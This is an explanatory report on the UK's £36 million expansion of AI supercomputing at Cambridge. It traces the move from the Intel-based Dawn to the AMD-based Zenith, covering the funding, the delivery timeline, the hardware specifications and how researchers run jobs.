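# The UK's £36 million expansion of the Cambridge AI supercomputer, from Dawn to Zenith

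## What are Dawn and the AI Research Resource?

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a British government programme that gives researchers, small firms and public bodies free time on publicly funded supercomputers designed for artificial intelligence. Until the end of 2025 it had two machines: Dawn, which the University of Cambridge opened to its first users around the start of 2024, and the much larger Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. In January 2026 the UK government's press release *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* announced £36 million to raise the programme's capacity at Cambridge sixfold. The money bought a new machine called Zenith. The meaning of "six times" and the fairness of the price both depend on how engineers measure these computers and on what Cambridge already had.

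### GPUs, FLOPS and precision

A supercomputer is a large collection of servers, called nodes, connected by a network fast enough to let them work on a single problem. Each node contains one or two central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips found in any computer, and in an AI machine it also contains several graphics processing units (GPUs). A CPU has a few dozen cores that each work quickly through varied instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simpler circuits that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which requires much the same calculation for each of millions of pixels. GPUs also suit neural networks, because running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers together, and most of those multiplications can be done at the same time.

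The AIRR awards computing time in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so a job that uses 64 GPUs for 36 hours (the provisional limits in the University of Cambridge's *Running jobs on DAWN*) takes 2,304 GPU hours. Dawn's 1,024 GPUs would supply about nine million GPU hours if they all ran nonstop for a year. Awards on different machines are hard to compare because a faster chip does more calculation in an hour.

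Supercomputer speed is usually measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. Computers store floating-point numbers in a binary version of scientific notation, as digits and an exponent, and an operation is a single addition or multiplication. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. The University of Cambridge calculated that everyone on earth would have to do sums day and night for more than four years to match one second of an exaflop machine's work.

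A FLOPS figure means little without its precision, the number of bits the computer uses to store each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits. The standard 16-bit format carries about three, and AI chips also work with 8 bits or even 4. Using fewer bits is faster because the chip can process more numbers at once. *Dawn*, a set of slides from late 2023 by the Cambridge engineer Kacper Kornet, describes a GPU with 1,024 small calculating units that each take in 512 bits at a time, enough for eight 64-bit numbers or thirty-two 16-bit ones. Numbers with fewer bits also take up less memory and move around the machine faster.

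AI can usually live with the rounding. Suppose a language model is choosing the next word of a sentence and gives "cat" a score of 0.8134 and "dog" a score of 0.1127. Round both to two digits and the model still picks "cat". A weather simulation is less forgiving, because it moves forward in small steps and each step starts from the result of the one before. Take air at 288 kelvin, about 15°C, that warms by a hundredth of a degree per step. In the standard 16-bit format the available values around 288 lie a quarter of a degree apart, so 288.01 rounds straight back to 288. After a thousand steps the air should be ten degrees warmer, and in the simulation it has not warmed at all. With 64 bits the gaps shrink to less than a trillionth of a degree and the total comes out right. (Training a neural network also means adding up many tiny corrections, so programmers often keep those running totals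 at a higher precision and do the bulk of the multiplying at a lower one.)

### The machine at Cambridge

Dawn consists of 256 Dell servers with four Intel Data Center GPU Max 1550 chips each, or 1,024 GPUs in total, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* documentation. Each GPU has 128 gigabytes of memory. Each server, or node, also has two Intel CPUs with 96 cores in total and 1,024 gigabytes of ordinary memory. A neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, must fit in GPU memory for the chips to work at full speed. The 512 gigabytes of GPU memory in one node could hold a network of roughly 250 billion parameters at 16 bits each, though training a network that size would take several times as much memory and therefore many nodes.

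When a job spreads over many nodes, the network between them becomes as important as the chips. Each of Dawn's nodes has four links of 200 gigabits per second. Kornet describes the network's layout as a "fully non-blocking fat tree", which means it has enough switches and cables for all the nodes to communicate at full speed simultaneously. The network took 34 kilometres of cable. The processors are cooled by liquid. *Breaking Dawn*, a 2024 article in the trade magazine Data Center Dynamics, puts the data centre's power usage effectiveness at 1.14, meaning that for every 100 units of electricity the computers use, cooling and other overheads use another 14.

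The university's Research Computing Services built Dawn with Intel and Dell in 2023. Their other partners were the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which runs the country's fusion research, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The UKAEA wanted computing power to design a prototype fusion power plant. It also wanted a way to work with American laboratories on Aurora, a far bigger machine at Argonne National Laboratory that the authority's Rob Akers called Dawn's "big sister". StackHPC, a small British company, worked on the software researchers use to access the system.

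It is not entirely clear who paid. Data Center Dynamics reported that Intel and Dell had offered to fund the first phase in full, but the university's acknowledgement text credits the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), through UKRI, as well as the two companies. Some public money was evidently used, but neither source gives the split.

Paul Calleja, who directs Research Computing Services, gave two reasons for choosing Intel over Nvidia, which dominates the AI chip market: Intel's commitment to open software and a wish to widen the country's range of suppliers. The choice made more work for users, because most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software system, and CUDA code does not run on Intel's GPUs. When Cambridge invited its staff and postgraduates to propose early projects, ai@cam's *New AI Research Resource* (2023), a notice from the university's AI programme,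 told applicants to write their code with Intel's alternative, oneAPI, or to use standard AI libraries that already had an Intel version. Kornet pointed to a free tool that converts CUDA programs and is "supposed to do 80% to 90% of work", which leaves programmers to do the rest by hand.

The public measure of Dawn's speed is its score on Linpack, a test in which a computer solves an enormous set of linear equations at 64-bit precision. The *Dawn* entry in TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's supercomputers, lists 19.46 petaflops, about 36 per cent of the theoretical peak of 53.85. Engineers ran the test on 243 of the 256 nodes only three weeks after the nodes were delivered, so haste may partly explain the low percentage. Dawn's score is 4.7 times the 4.12 petaflops of Cambridge's previous GPU machine, close to the "five times" that ai@cam advertised.

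The university called Dawn the UK's fastest AI supercomputer. Data Center Dynamics thought this dubious, because Archer2, the national scientific machine at Edinburgh, had scored 20 petaflops on the same test, Linpack. The magazine also pointed out that Linpack is a poor guide to AI work, and Intel had not published results at 8 or 16 bits. Archer2 runs almost entirely on CPUs, so the university was probably right about AI specifically, at least until Isambard-AI arrived. Dawn's Linpack score was the same in June 2025 as in November 2023, but its world ranking had fallen from 40th to 82nd.

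### The summit pledge and the slow start

Dawn was part of a larger plan. In the summer of 2022 the government commissioned the Future of Compute Review, an independent review of the country's computing needs. In March 2023 the review concluded that a lack of capacity was holding back British science. Its recommendations included a national computing facility for AI, and the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, set aside £100 million for it in that month's Budget.

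On 1 November 2023, the opening day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, tripled the sum to £300 million. The UK government's announcement, *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, assigned £225 million of it to Isambard-AI and named Dawn as the second machine. Together the two machines were to have more than 30 times the capacity of the largest public AI computers then in the country. The Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that studied the dangers of the most advanced models, would have priority access, and the new AI Safety Institute would use the machines too. Besides safety research, the government justified the machines mainly by their use in drug discovery, clean energy and climate modelling. Later that month it promised the AIRR a further £500 million in the Autumn Statement, its end-of-year budget announcement.

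Isambard-AI is by far the larger of the two. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a CPU and a GPU in one package. Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied the system, and the University of Bristol operates it. The government expected it in the summer of 2024 but formally launched it a year later.

Dawn was also later than the first announcements implied. In *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, UKRI promised a fully operational machine by the end of 2023, and Calleja called it "deployed and ready to use now" that November. The Cambridge team began with 16 nodes (64 GPUs) and seven invited research groups in December, and planned to open all 256 nodes by the end of January 2024. National access took much longer. The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer on 27 April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that Dawn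 was "not yet publicly operational" in July 2024, when early users and engineers were sharing about 400 of its chips. He did not account for the other 600 or so. All 1,024 were in public service by July 2025, about twenty months after the summit.

### What happened to Dawn's second phase?

From the beginning Cambridge described the 1,024-GPU machine as Dawn Phase 1. Calleja said in November 2023 that the partners hoped to deliver a second phase in 2024, "if taken forward", with ten times the performance. In February 2024 the University of Cambridge's *The Rise of Dawn* repeated the condition and reported that Calleja was "aiming" for the tenfold machine, without naming a year. Data Center Dynamics was more confident, reporting that the second phase would arrive later in 2024 and be funded by the government, which it said had promised £500 million for the project. A tenfold gain on the Linpack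 test would have given Cambridge one of the ten fastest machines in the world at the time.

Labour won the general election in July 2024, and at the start of August DSIT confirmed that it had shelved £1.3 billion of the previous government's computing plans. According to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, this consisted of the £500 million for the AIRR and £800 million for an exascale supercomputer at Edinburgh, meaning one that reaches an exaflop. The government had already distributed the £300 million from the Bletchley announcement, as City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reported, so Isambard-AI and the first phase of Dawn went ahead.

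The two parties disagreed about whether the £1.3 billion had ever been funded. DSIT said Conservative ministers had promised the money without allocating it in the department's budget. Peter Kyle, the new Technology Secretary, told a parliamentary committee in November that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", as Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) records. Andrew Griffith, Kyle's Conservative shadow, had responded to the original decision by saying that officials expected the department to underspend that year. These claims could both be true, since spare money in one year's budget is not a commitment to pay for several years of construction. Griffith did not put a figure on the underspend. The trade body techUK warned that Britain would lose ground to other countries unless ministers quickly produced new proposals.

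It is unclear whether this decision ended the second phase of Dawn, and nobody seems to have announced a cancellation. Only the Data Center Dynamics article ties the £500 million to Dawn, and it seems to overstate the connection. ai@cam described the sum in 2023 as support for the AIRR as a whole, and so did Computer Weekly when the government withdrew it. A second phase would most likely have drawn on the £500 million and had no other large source of money once it was gone. The best evidence that the expansion did not go ahead is the chip count in Narayan's answer. Dawn had about 1,024 Intel accelerators in both July 2025 and April 2026, so it had not grown tenfold.

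Intel's plans would have made a later revival awkward. In January 2025, about six months after the funding decision, the company cancelled Falcon Shores, the data-centre GPU it was counting on (Meyer, 2025, *Intel's AI dreams slip further out of reach*, Fortune). The cancellation cannot have caused the funding decision, but it meant that anyone who wanted to extend Dawn with newer Intel chips in 2025 could not have used the planned successor.

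### New money in 2025

In the summer of 2024, the Labour government asked Matt Clifford, one of the organisers of the Bletchley summit, to write a national plan for AI. It published the result, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, on 13 January 2025. Clifford's second recommendation was to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, starting within six months. He argued that this expansion was necessary just to keep pace with the growth of AI, or to "run to stand still", and that it would not need twenty times the money because chips keep improving. In advice relevant to Cambridge's later purchase, he also said the government should use a range of hardware providers to avoid dependence on one company and get better value.

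Ministers accepted the target the same day. In the *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), they also promised a new supercomputing facility that would at least double the AIRR's capacity, with its site and suppliers to be chosen during 2025. They said researchers and small firms would start getting time on Dawn and Isambard-AI early that year. The early access went ahead, but the new facility had not opened by the end of 2025, and the AIRR still had only two clusters when Narayan answered Parliament in April 2026.

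The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published on 17 July, committed up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030. Over £1 billion of this was for the AIRR, with annual investment due to pass £300 million in 2029. Up to £750 million was for a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh, which restored most of the sum the same government had shelved eleven months earlier. In the roadmap, DSIT acknowledged that public machines were routinely oversubscribed, that some researchers were scaling down their ambitions to fit, and that most of the country's systems would reach the end of their working lives within 18 months.

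The roadmap also introduced the "AI exaflop", the unit in which the government now measures the programme's capacity. It put the AIRR at 21 AI exaflops in 2025 and set a target of 420 for 2030. In 2023 the government had described Isambard-AI, which supplies most of the total, as a machine of over 200 petaflops, about a hundredth of 21 exaflops. The number of chips barely changed in between, so differences in numerical precision must account for most of the gap. The 2023 figure fits the 64-bit arithmetic that Linpack measures. The roadmap's figure can only refer to the lower-precision arithmetic that is sufficient for AI, although the roadmap's definition of the exaflop does not specify the number of bits.

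Kyle switched on Isambard-AI in Bristol on the day the roadmap appeared, and the UK government's *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs* declared the AIRR "fully up and running". The government's later *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* estimates that the two clusters will have cost about £350 million by 2030. At the end of 2025, Dawn, in Cambridge, had only 1,024 of the AIRR's 6,472 chips, about 16 per cent, and was still running on the GPUs that Dell and Intel had installed in 2023.

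## What was promised in January 2026, and what was delivered?

When DSIT announced the £36 million on 26 January 2026, it promised the sixfold increase at Cambridge by that spring. The money was less than 2 per cent of the £2 billion already committed to public computing. Cambridge got a new machine with the chips the government had described, but it did not open to ordinary applicants until October. It also replaced Dawn in the main access routes, a change ministers had not mentioned in January.

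### The promises

The UK government gave two versions of the deadline in its press release. In the summary, it promised the increase "by spring 2026". Further down, it said the extra power would arrive "as early as Spring 2026", which is a looser commitment.

The government also promised that UK researchers and start-ups would be able to use the new capacity free of charge. It would consist of AMD's MI355X GPUs, the first AMD chips in the AIRR. Dell would supply the servers and StackHPC the software, as they had for Dawn. Ministers expected the expansion to lead to earlier diagnosis, shorter waiting times and better climate modelling, but nobody could check those hopes within a year.

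The promises about suppliers were all kept. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* lists eight AMD MI355X GPUs in each node, and TOP500 (2026) lists Dell as the manufacturer. UKRI's call for applications, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, names StackHPC as a partner in building Zenith. UKRI gives successful applicants free GPU hours but no cash.

The government also said in the press release, less clearly, that the investment included "backing a new National Computational Resource supercomputer at Cambridge", which would enhance the country's computing power "even further". This refers to the National Compute Resource (NCR) programme, UKRI's set of four university supercomputers for general research. UKRI's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers* describes users ranging from engineers designing greener planes to historians working on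 digital archives. Birmingham and Cambridge were to have GPU systems, while Edinburgh and University College London (UCL) would have CPU ones.

Cambridge seems to have got only one new machine, Zenith, for both the AIRR and the NCR programme, though a reader could easily have concluded that each was getting its own. John Taylor, StackHPC's chief executive, even referred to "these new systems" in the press release. But the University of Cambridge asks people who publish results from Zenith to credit both programmes, and supplies a grant number for each. AIRR users therefore share the machine with NCR users, so the AIRR gains less than Zenith's full capacity.

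### Who paid the £36 million?

The government published only the £36 million total. *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*, an article in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, gives the breakdown as £16 million from DSIT and £20 million from UKRI. There seems to be no official confirmation of those two sums. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a July notice seeking a host for a later AIRR machine, states that DSIT and UKRI "jointly funded" Zenith but doesn't give amounts.

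UKRI put £76 million into the four NCR systems but did not say how much each university would get. ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research* reports £19.5 million for Edinburgh, £19.5 million for UCL and £18 million for Birmingham, which leaves £19 million for Cambridge. Since all these figures are rounded, that is close enough to Varsity's £20 million for UKRI's share to make the newspaper's split credible.

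If so, the government and UKRI announced roughly the same £20 million twice, once as part of the £36 million for Cambridge and once as part of the £76 million for the NCR programme. Any total of British spending on public computing should count it only once. The NCR money covers equipment and five years of expert service, up to 2031, so some of the £36 million probably pays for staff and support, and the hardware may have cost less than the full amount.

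### Was it an upgrade to Dawn?

The January announcement did not use the name Zenith, and most readers would have thought Dawn itself was getting new chips. Tariq Hussain, who runs Dell's British public-sector business, described integrating servers with AMD accelerators "into the DAWN supercomputer". John Aston, the university's pro-vice-chancellor for research, said the investment was "expanding the power of Cambridge's DAWN supercomputer".

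Journalists understandably took this at face value. Computer Weekly reported that the government was putting £36 million into Dawn, and the Dutch technology site Techzine ran the headline *DAWN supercomputer gets upgrade and swaps Intel for AMD*. Varsity came closer to what happened, reporting that the money would equip Dawn with new chips and support "a new system known as Zenith".

The University of Cambridge removed Dawn's name when it republished the press release, even from Aston's quotation, which became "expanding the power of Cambridge's supercomputer". The university may have been trying to correct the impression that the chips were going into Dawn, or the change may have been routine editing.

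No AMD chips seem to have gone into Dawn. In November 2026 the University of Cambridge still listed only Dawn's original Intel GPUs. Zenith has its own servers, login computers and job queue, and TOP500 ranked it separately in June 2026, in 68th place.

Government accounting might explain the confusion. The university gives the same grant number, ST/Z000890/1, in its acknowledgement texts for Dawn and for the AIRR share of Zenith. Officials may have paid for Zenith by extending Dawn's grant, in which case "expanding Dawn" would have been a fair description of the funding.

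Ministers had promised "more" chips at Cambridge, which suggests that the new ones would work alongside Dawn's 1,024. But Zenith is a separate machine that could replace Dawn, and applicants who wanted Cambridge time in late 2026 were offered Zenith instead. Researchers who had adapted their programs to Dawn's Intel chips may have to adapt them again.

### From contract to first users

Zenith was already on order when ministers announced it in January 2026, under a contract dating from late 2025. In University of Cambridge's *Zenith*, an article about the launch in June 2026, the computing team says it had spent 18 months on the work, which puts the start around December 2024. The government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, and Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, toured Dawn the same day, according to University of Cambridge's *Paul Calleja*, an index of news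 about the service's director.

Cambridge was also rebuilding the power and cooling systems of the data centre that houses Dawn to allow "the expansion of services", according to the University of Cambridge's *West Cambridge Data Centre Upgrade and Planned Disruption*. In March 2026 the centre had 1.3 megawatts of capacity. Engineers planned to move several rows of equipment to a new transformer, generators and backup supply between 13 and 15 April, which would raise the main hall's capacity to 1.8 megawatts. They would then test the whole system until 27 April.

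The University of Cambridge does not mention Zenith in this notice, so the connection is only a guess. If Zenith was going into the same hall, it probably could not have run at full power before the end of April. In December 2025 the university expected to finish the building work in early 2026, but by March it had scheduled the last stage for December 2026.

Engineers were still installing Zenith on 22 April. They had it working in time for the Linpack test for the June edition of TOP500, which showed that its processors and network could work together on a single large calculation. Before a machine is ready for the public, its operators also have to set up accounts, storage, software and support for hundreds of people with different needs.

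The formal launch took place on 10 June at the university's Ray Dolby Centre. James Frith, the minister for digital government, and Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, joined more than 80 guests, according to the University of Cambridge. The university also announced a research laboratory supported by AMD and Dell, and showed guests its plans for Sunrise, the fusion machine. National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* reports that Sunrise had separate funding of £45 million, which the government had announced in March.

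Zenith was not yet open to the public at that point. The UK government's guide for AIRR applicants, updated on 4 June, six days before the ceremony, offered time only on Isambard-AI and Dawn. But a few researchers were already using the new machine. Scott Hosking of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, told the launch audience that his team had improved a sea-ice forecasting system by retraining it on Zenith.

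Early access, a trial period in which a small number of users find faults before the system opens to everyone else, began in August. The University of Cambridge said then that Zenith was "not yet available for projects", and it admitted users by invitation.

Zenith opened to public applications on 15 October, when UKRI replaced Dawn with it in two calls. The Gateway call is open to researchers in universities, companies and other organisations, and the Rapid Access call is for small and medium-sized businesses. UKRI aims to get successful Rapid Access applicants onto a machine within two weeks and successful Gateway applicants within about a month. If it met those targets, the first people to apply through these routes were using Zenith by the end of October or the middle of November.

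### Has full service begun?

The plan was for Zenith to enter full production in the last quarter of 2026. In computing centres, "production" means that operators consider a machine stable enough for routine work and offer users normal support. Neither the university nor UKRI seems to have announced that Zenith has reached this stage.

The best evidence comes from the user guide. By 22 November the University of Cambridge had removed the warning that Zenith was unavailable for projects and was calling it "a newly launched service", with time allocated by outside bodies. This suggests that Zenith was effectively in production, but the guide still introduces the hardware with the date it entered early access, and some faults remained. For example, torchrun, a common tool for starting AI training jobs, worked only within a single node because communication between nodes failed. Users could still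 run large jobs with two other tools.

### Did it arrive by spring?

Whether the government met its deadline depends on what counts as delivery. The table uses a cut-off of 31 May, the end of spring in the Met Office's calendar.

| Meaning of "delivered" | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine installed and working | Between late April and June 2026 | Possibly on time |
| Formal launch | 10 June 2026 | 10 days late |
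| Early access for invited users | August 2026 | At least two months late |
| Open to applications through the main routes | 15 October 2026 | Four and a half months late |
| Full production service | Planned for October to December 2026, not announced by late November | At least four months late |

The government missed its spring target if "available" has its ordinary meaning. It had promised chips "available free of charge to UK researchers and start-ups", but researchers could not apply to use them until 15 October. A more generous reading of the first two rows is possible, because the launch itself fell within spring by the astronomical calendar, which ends the season at the solstice on 21 June.

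The delay was short by the AIRR's earlier standards. Zenith took less than nine months to go from announcement to open applications, while Dawn took about twenty months to reach full public service. Zenith's schedule was helped by a contract that was already in place.

It is also unclear why DSIT chose such an early date. UKRI, which was apparently paying for more than half of Zenith, expected the four NCR systems to be "fully up and running" in 2026 to 2027, with at least two launching in summer 2026. Zenith is on schedule by that timetable. DSIT may have meant the date the hardware would be delivered, or it may have been optimistic about how long testing would take.

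### Is Dawn still running?

Public accounts of Dawn's future differed during the summer. Around the time of Zenith's launch, Cambridge University Hospitals, the local NHS trust, described it as a replacement for Dawn, according to the health technology site HTN. In July, the University of Cambridge presented Zenith and Dawn together as its contribution to the AIRR. In a notice on 29 July, DSIT still named Dawn as the current Cambridge machine and described Zenith as "further capacity".

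Dawn went offline on 27 June during a record heatwave, and users did not get full access back until 6 July, according to *Too hot to compute* (2026), a post by the weather data company OpenWeather. The data centre's cooling equipment reportedly could not cope. Scientific Computing World also covered the shutdown in *Heatwave forces temporary shutdown of Cambridge's Dawn AI supercomputer*. The same data centre had a chiller failure the previous August, which took the university two weeks to resolve. There is no evidence that these breakdowns influenced the decision to stop offering Dawn to new applicants, and Zenith was on order before the June shutdown.

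Since 15 October, new applicants have been unable to choose Dawn through Gateway or Rapid Access. By 18 November, the UK government's main page for the programme, *AI Research Resource*, listed only Isambard-AI and Zenith as the machines on offer, although Intel was still among the partners.

Dawn still appeared to be in service in mid-November. The university's guide to getting access to it had no retirement notice, and the Zenith guide referred to Dawn as a service that people could log in to. Existing awards are one reason to keep it running. Gateway and Rapid Access projects last three months, so one that started on Dawn just before the October change would continue until mid-January 2027. UKRI has also offered much larger awards, of 200,000 to a million GPU hours over six months, on either Dawn or Isambard-AI. Any that started on Dawn after June 2026 would also run into 2027.

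Dawn is most likely closed to new applicants on the main national routes and still finishing work for existing users. It may also be serving Cambridge's own researchers or the UK Atomic Energy Authority, but there seems to be no published plan or retirement date for it. Remaining users can expect at least one more interruption. In March the university provisionally scheduled the last stage of the data centre's electrical work for 8 to 15 December 2026, and warned that it could require a full shutdown of up to eight days, plus the time needed to power down and restart.

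## How does the new machine, Zenith, work?

Like Dawn, Zenith has Dell servers full of GPUs, a fast network connecting the servers, and a scheduler that shares the GPUs among users. The main change is that the GPUs are made by AMD instead of Intel. Each has more than twice the memory of one of Dawn's, and AI programs written for Nvidia's hardware usually run on it without changes.

### The chip

AMD launched the Instinct MI355X in June 2025. It contains 185 billion transistors, organised into 256 compute units that work in parallel. Each compute unit has 64 stream processors, which do ordinary arithmetic, and four matrix cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

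The chip's peak speed at 64-bit precision is 78.6 teraflops, or 78.6 trillion operations per second (a teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop). Each of the 16,384 stream processors can do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, and the clock runs at up to 2.4 billion ticks per second, so the peak is 16,384 × 2 × 2.4 billion. Real programs run slower because the circuits spend some of their time waiting for data.

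The matrix cores are far faster with shorter numbers. The speeds in this table are the peaks that AMD publishes for one chip.

| Bits per number | Peak speed (petaflops) | Multiple of 64-bit speed | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.079 | 1 | Physical simulation |
| 32 | 0.157 | 2 | Less sensitive simulation, running totals in AI training |
| 16 | 2.5 | 32 | Training neural networks |
| 8 | 5.0 | 64 | Running language models, some training |
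| 6 or 4 | 10.1 | 128 | Running compressed models |

Four bits can represent only 16 different values. To cover a wider range, the chip uses a technique called microscaling, in which each block of 32 neighbouring numbers shares a scale factor. If a block's scale factor is one thousandth, a stored value of 3 means 0.003, and the next block can have a different scale factor. The shared factor takes up 8 bits, so each number takes up 4.25 bits on average.

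AMD gave up some 64-bit speed to get these results. According to heise online's *AMD sacrifices classic computing power for AI in the Instinct MI350X/MI355X*, the company halved the matrix cores' 64-bit speed from the previous generation of chips but did not make the same cut to the stream processors. Both kinds of circuit peak at 78.6 teraflops at 64 bits, so the matrix cores have no advantage there.

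Each chip has 288 GiB (about 309 gigabytes) of memory. The chip can read this memory at 8 terabytes per second, which for many AI jobs matters more than the speed of its arithmetic. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially all of the model's parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, so one reading takes 17.5 milliseconds. That limits the chip to about 57 tokens per second for a single user, even if the arithmetic takes no time. Storing the parameters at 8 bits halves the reading time and doubles the limit. Operators can also answer many users together, because one reading of the parameters can serve all of them.

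### Eight chips in a server

A Zenith node has eight of these GPUs and two 64-core AMD EPYC 9575F CPUs. The CPUs prepare data, start the GPUs' work and run any parts of a program that don't suit a GPU. Together, the eight GPUs can read their memory at 64 terabytes per second. TOP500 identifies the server as Dell's PowerEdge XE9785L, which is about 14 centimetres high and weighs up to 95 kilograms, according to Dell (2025).

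Every GPU has a direct link to each of the other seven. AMD's product documents list different speeds for these links, from 144 to 160 gigabytes per second. Even the highest figure is only a fiftieth of the speed at which a GPU reads its own memory. Programmers who split a model across the eight GPUs therefore try to have each GPU work mainly on its own share of the parameters and send the others only small intermediate results.

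### How large a model fits in one node?

The eight GPUs have 2,304 GiB of memory between them, or about 2.47 trillion bytes. Dividing this by the size of a parameter gives the largest model that one node could hold:

| Bits per parameter | Bytes per parameter | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 1.2 trillion parameters |
| 8 | 1 | 2.5 trillion parameters |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.9 trillion parameters |

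These are upper limits. Microscaling's shared factors also take up memory, which lowers the 4-bit limit to about 4.7 trillion parameters. A language model also needs memory for intermediate results from the text so far, which grow with every token and every extra user. If these results took up a fifth of the memory, the limit at 16 bits would be about a trillion parameters. One of Dawn's nodes has 512 GiB of GPU memory, so a Zenith node can hold a model 4.5 times as large.

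Training takes much more memory than running a finished model. In a common method, the computer keeps the following for every parameter:

- the parameter itself at 16 bits (2 bytes)
- its gradient, which shows how changing the parameter would affect the model's error (2 bytes)
- a 32-bit copy of the parameter for adding up corrections (4 bytes)
- two running averages of past gradients, which determine the size of the next correction (8 bytes)

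That makes 16 bytes per parameter, eight times the 2 bytes needed to run the model. One node could then train a model of at most 155 billion parameters, and in practice a smaller one, because training also stores the intermediate results of each layer of the network. A model of 1.2 trillion parameters, which one node can just hold to run, would need at least eight nodes to train.

Many researchers avoid most of this memory use by adapting an existing model. With a method called LoRA, they keep the original parameters fixed and train a small set of new ones, so only the new ones need gradients and running averages. Tom's Hardware reports AMD's results for adapting the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 this way. The MI355X took 10.18 minutes and Nvidia's GB200 took 11.15. AMD used 4-bit numbers but compared its run with an older Nvidia result that used 8-bit numbers, so this is weak evidence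 that the AMD chip is faster.

### Network, storage and cooling

Jobs that need more than eight GPUs depend on the network between nodes. Zenith uses a version of InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, with links that each carry 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, twice as much as each of Dawn's. Dawn has four links per node, but Cambridge doesn't seem to have published how many Zenith has.

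The number of links greatly affects training speed. When several nodes train one model, each usually works on different examples, and they combine their gradients before the next step. The 16-bit gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes. Sending them once would take 2.8 seconds over a single link, but could take 0.35 seconds over eight. Dell's technical guide lists only one InfiniBand switch for this type of rack, and it is made by Nvidia, so Zenith's AMD chips probably communicate through Nvidia equipment.

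Cambridge describes a single Zenith node in detail but has not published the total number of nodes either. Data Center Dynamics reported at the launch that the precise specifications were still undisclosed, in an article republished by BeBeez as *Cambridge University launches £36m Zenith supercomputer* (2026). Zenith's core count in TOP500 implies 72 nodes, or 576 GPUs, but that entry is somewhat doubtful because Sunrise, a larger machine, is listed with the same core count.

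The University of Cambridge refers Zenith users to the file systems described in its *File and I/O Management*. Each user has a 50-gigabyte home directory for code and results, and the system saves a recoverable copy every hour. The directory is too small for many AI models, and the software packages for a Python project alone can take up several gigabytes. Larger files go on Lustre, a file system that distributes data over many storage devices so that many nodes can read it at once. By default, Cambridge's Lustre puts each file on one storage target, but users can spread a large file over as many as 24 to read it faster. The university does not back up the Lustre storage, so users must make their own copies of any files they need to keep.

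Cooling is a serious problem at this density. An MI355X can draw 1,400 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, so the eight in a node can draw 11.2 kilowatts before counting the CPUs. In Dell's server, liquid flows through metal plates on the processors. AMD specifies 2.1 litres of water and antifreeze per minute for each GPU. At full power the liquid would warm by roughly 10°C as it passed through.

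The liquid can be as warm as 43°C when it enters, so in principle a data centre can cool it with outside air even on a hot day. Fans cool the other parts of the server, so the room also needs cold air. Dawn's processors are liquid-cooled too, but the data centre still had to shut Dawn down during the June heatwave.

### What happens when someone runs a job?

Suppose a researcher wants to adapt a language model using 16 GPUs for a day. She first accepts an invitation through the university's access portal and waits for the Cambridge team to confirm that her account is ready. She then connects to one of Zenith's login nodes with a password or key and a one-time code. (During early access in August, Zenith had no login nodes of its own and users had to go through Dawn's.)

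The login nodes are for preparing work, and their processors have a different design from those in the compute nodes, which do the calculations. The University of Cambridge therefore recommends doing development work in an interactive session on a compute node. A researcher might request one GPU for ten minutes, using a sixth of a GPU hour, to check that her program starts correctly. The system automatically allocates 16 CPU cores with each GPU.

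For the main job, she writes a short script that requests two nodes, with all eight GPUs in each, for 24 hours and names the project to charge for the time. She submits it to Slurm, a program that manages the queue on Zenith and many other supercomputers. Slurm holds the job until two nodes are free and the job's priority is high enough, then reserves the nodes and runs the script. She can log out and collect the results later.

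Sixteen GPUs for 24 hours come to 384 GPU hours, which Slurm deducts from the project's allowance. If the job finished after 20 hours, Slurm would normally deduct 320. Slurm counts all the GPUs a job has reserved, including any left idle by a mistake in the program, so it helps to check early, with AMD's amd-smi tool, that all of them are busy.

The university's Zenith guide gives no maximum size or length for a job. According to the University of Cambridge's *Policies*, the highest-priority jobs on Wilkes3, Cambridge's older GPU cluster, can use up to 64 GPUs for 36 hours, and Dawn's provisional limits were the same. If Zenith has similar limits, anyone training a model for a week will have to save its state regularly and resume in a new job whenever one reaches the time limit.

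### Which programs run on AMD's chips?

Nvidia's CUDA includes a programming language for GPUs, compilers that turn programs into instructions for the chip, and libraries of tuned routines for common tasks such as multiplying matrices. ROCm is AMD's counterpart. A program compiled for CUDA can't run directly on an AMD chip because the two companies' chips use different instructions.

Most AI researchers write in Python and use PyTorch, a free library that calls CUDA or ROCm for them, so they never write GPU instructions themselves. PyTorch's developers kept Nvidia's names in the AMD version. On Zenith, code that specifies a "cuda" device runs on an AMD GPU, and code that specifies "nccl", Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, uses AMD's equivalent. The university therefore tells users that PyTorch code written for Nvidia GPUs "generally runs unchanged".

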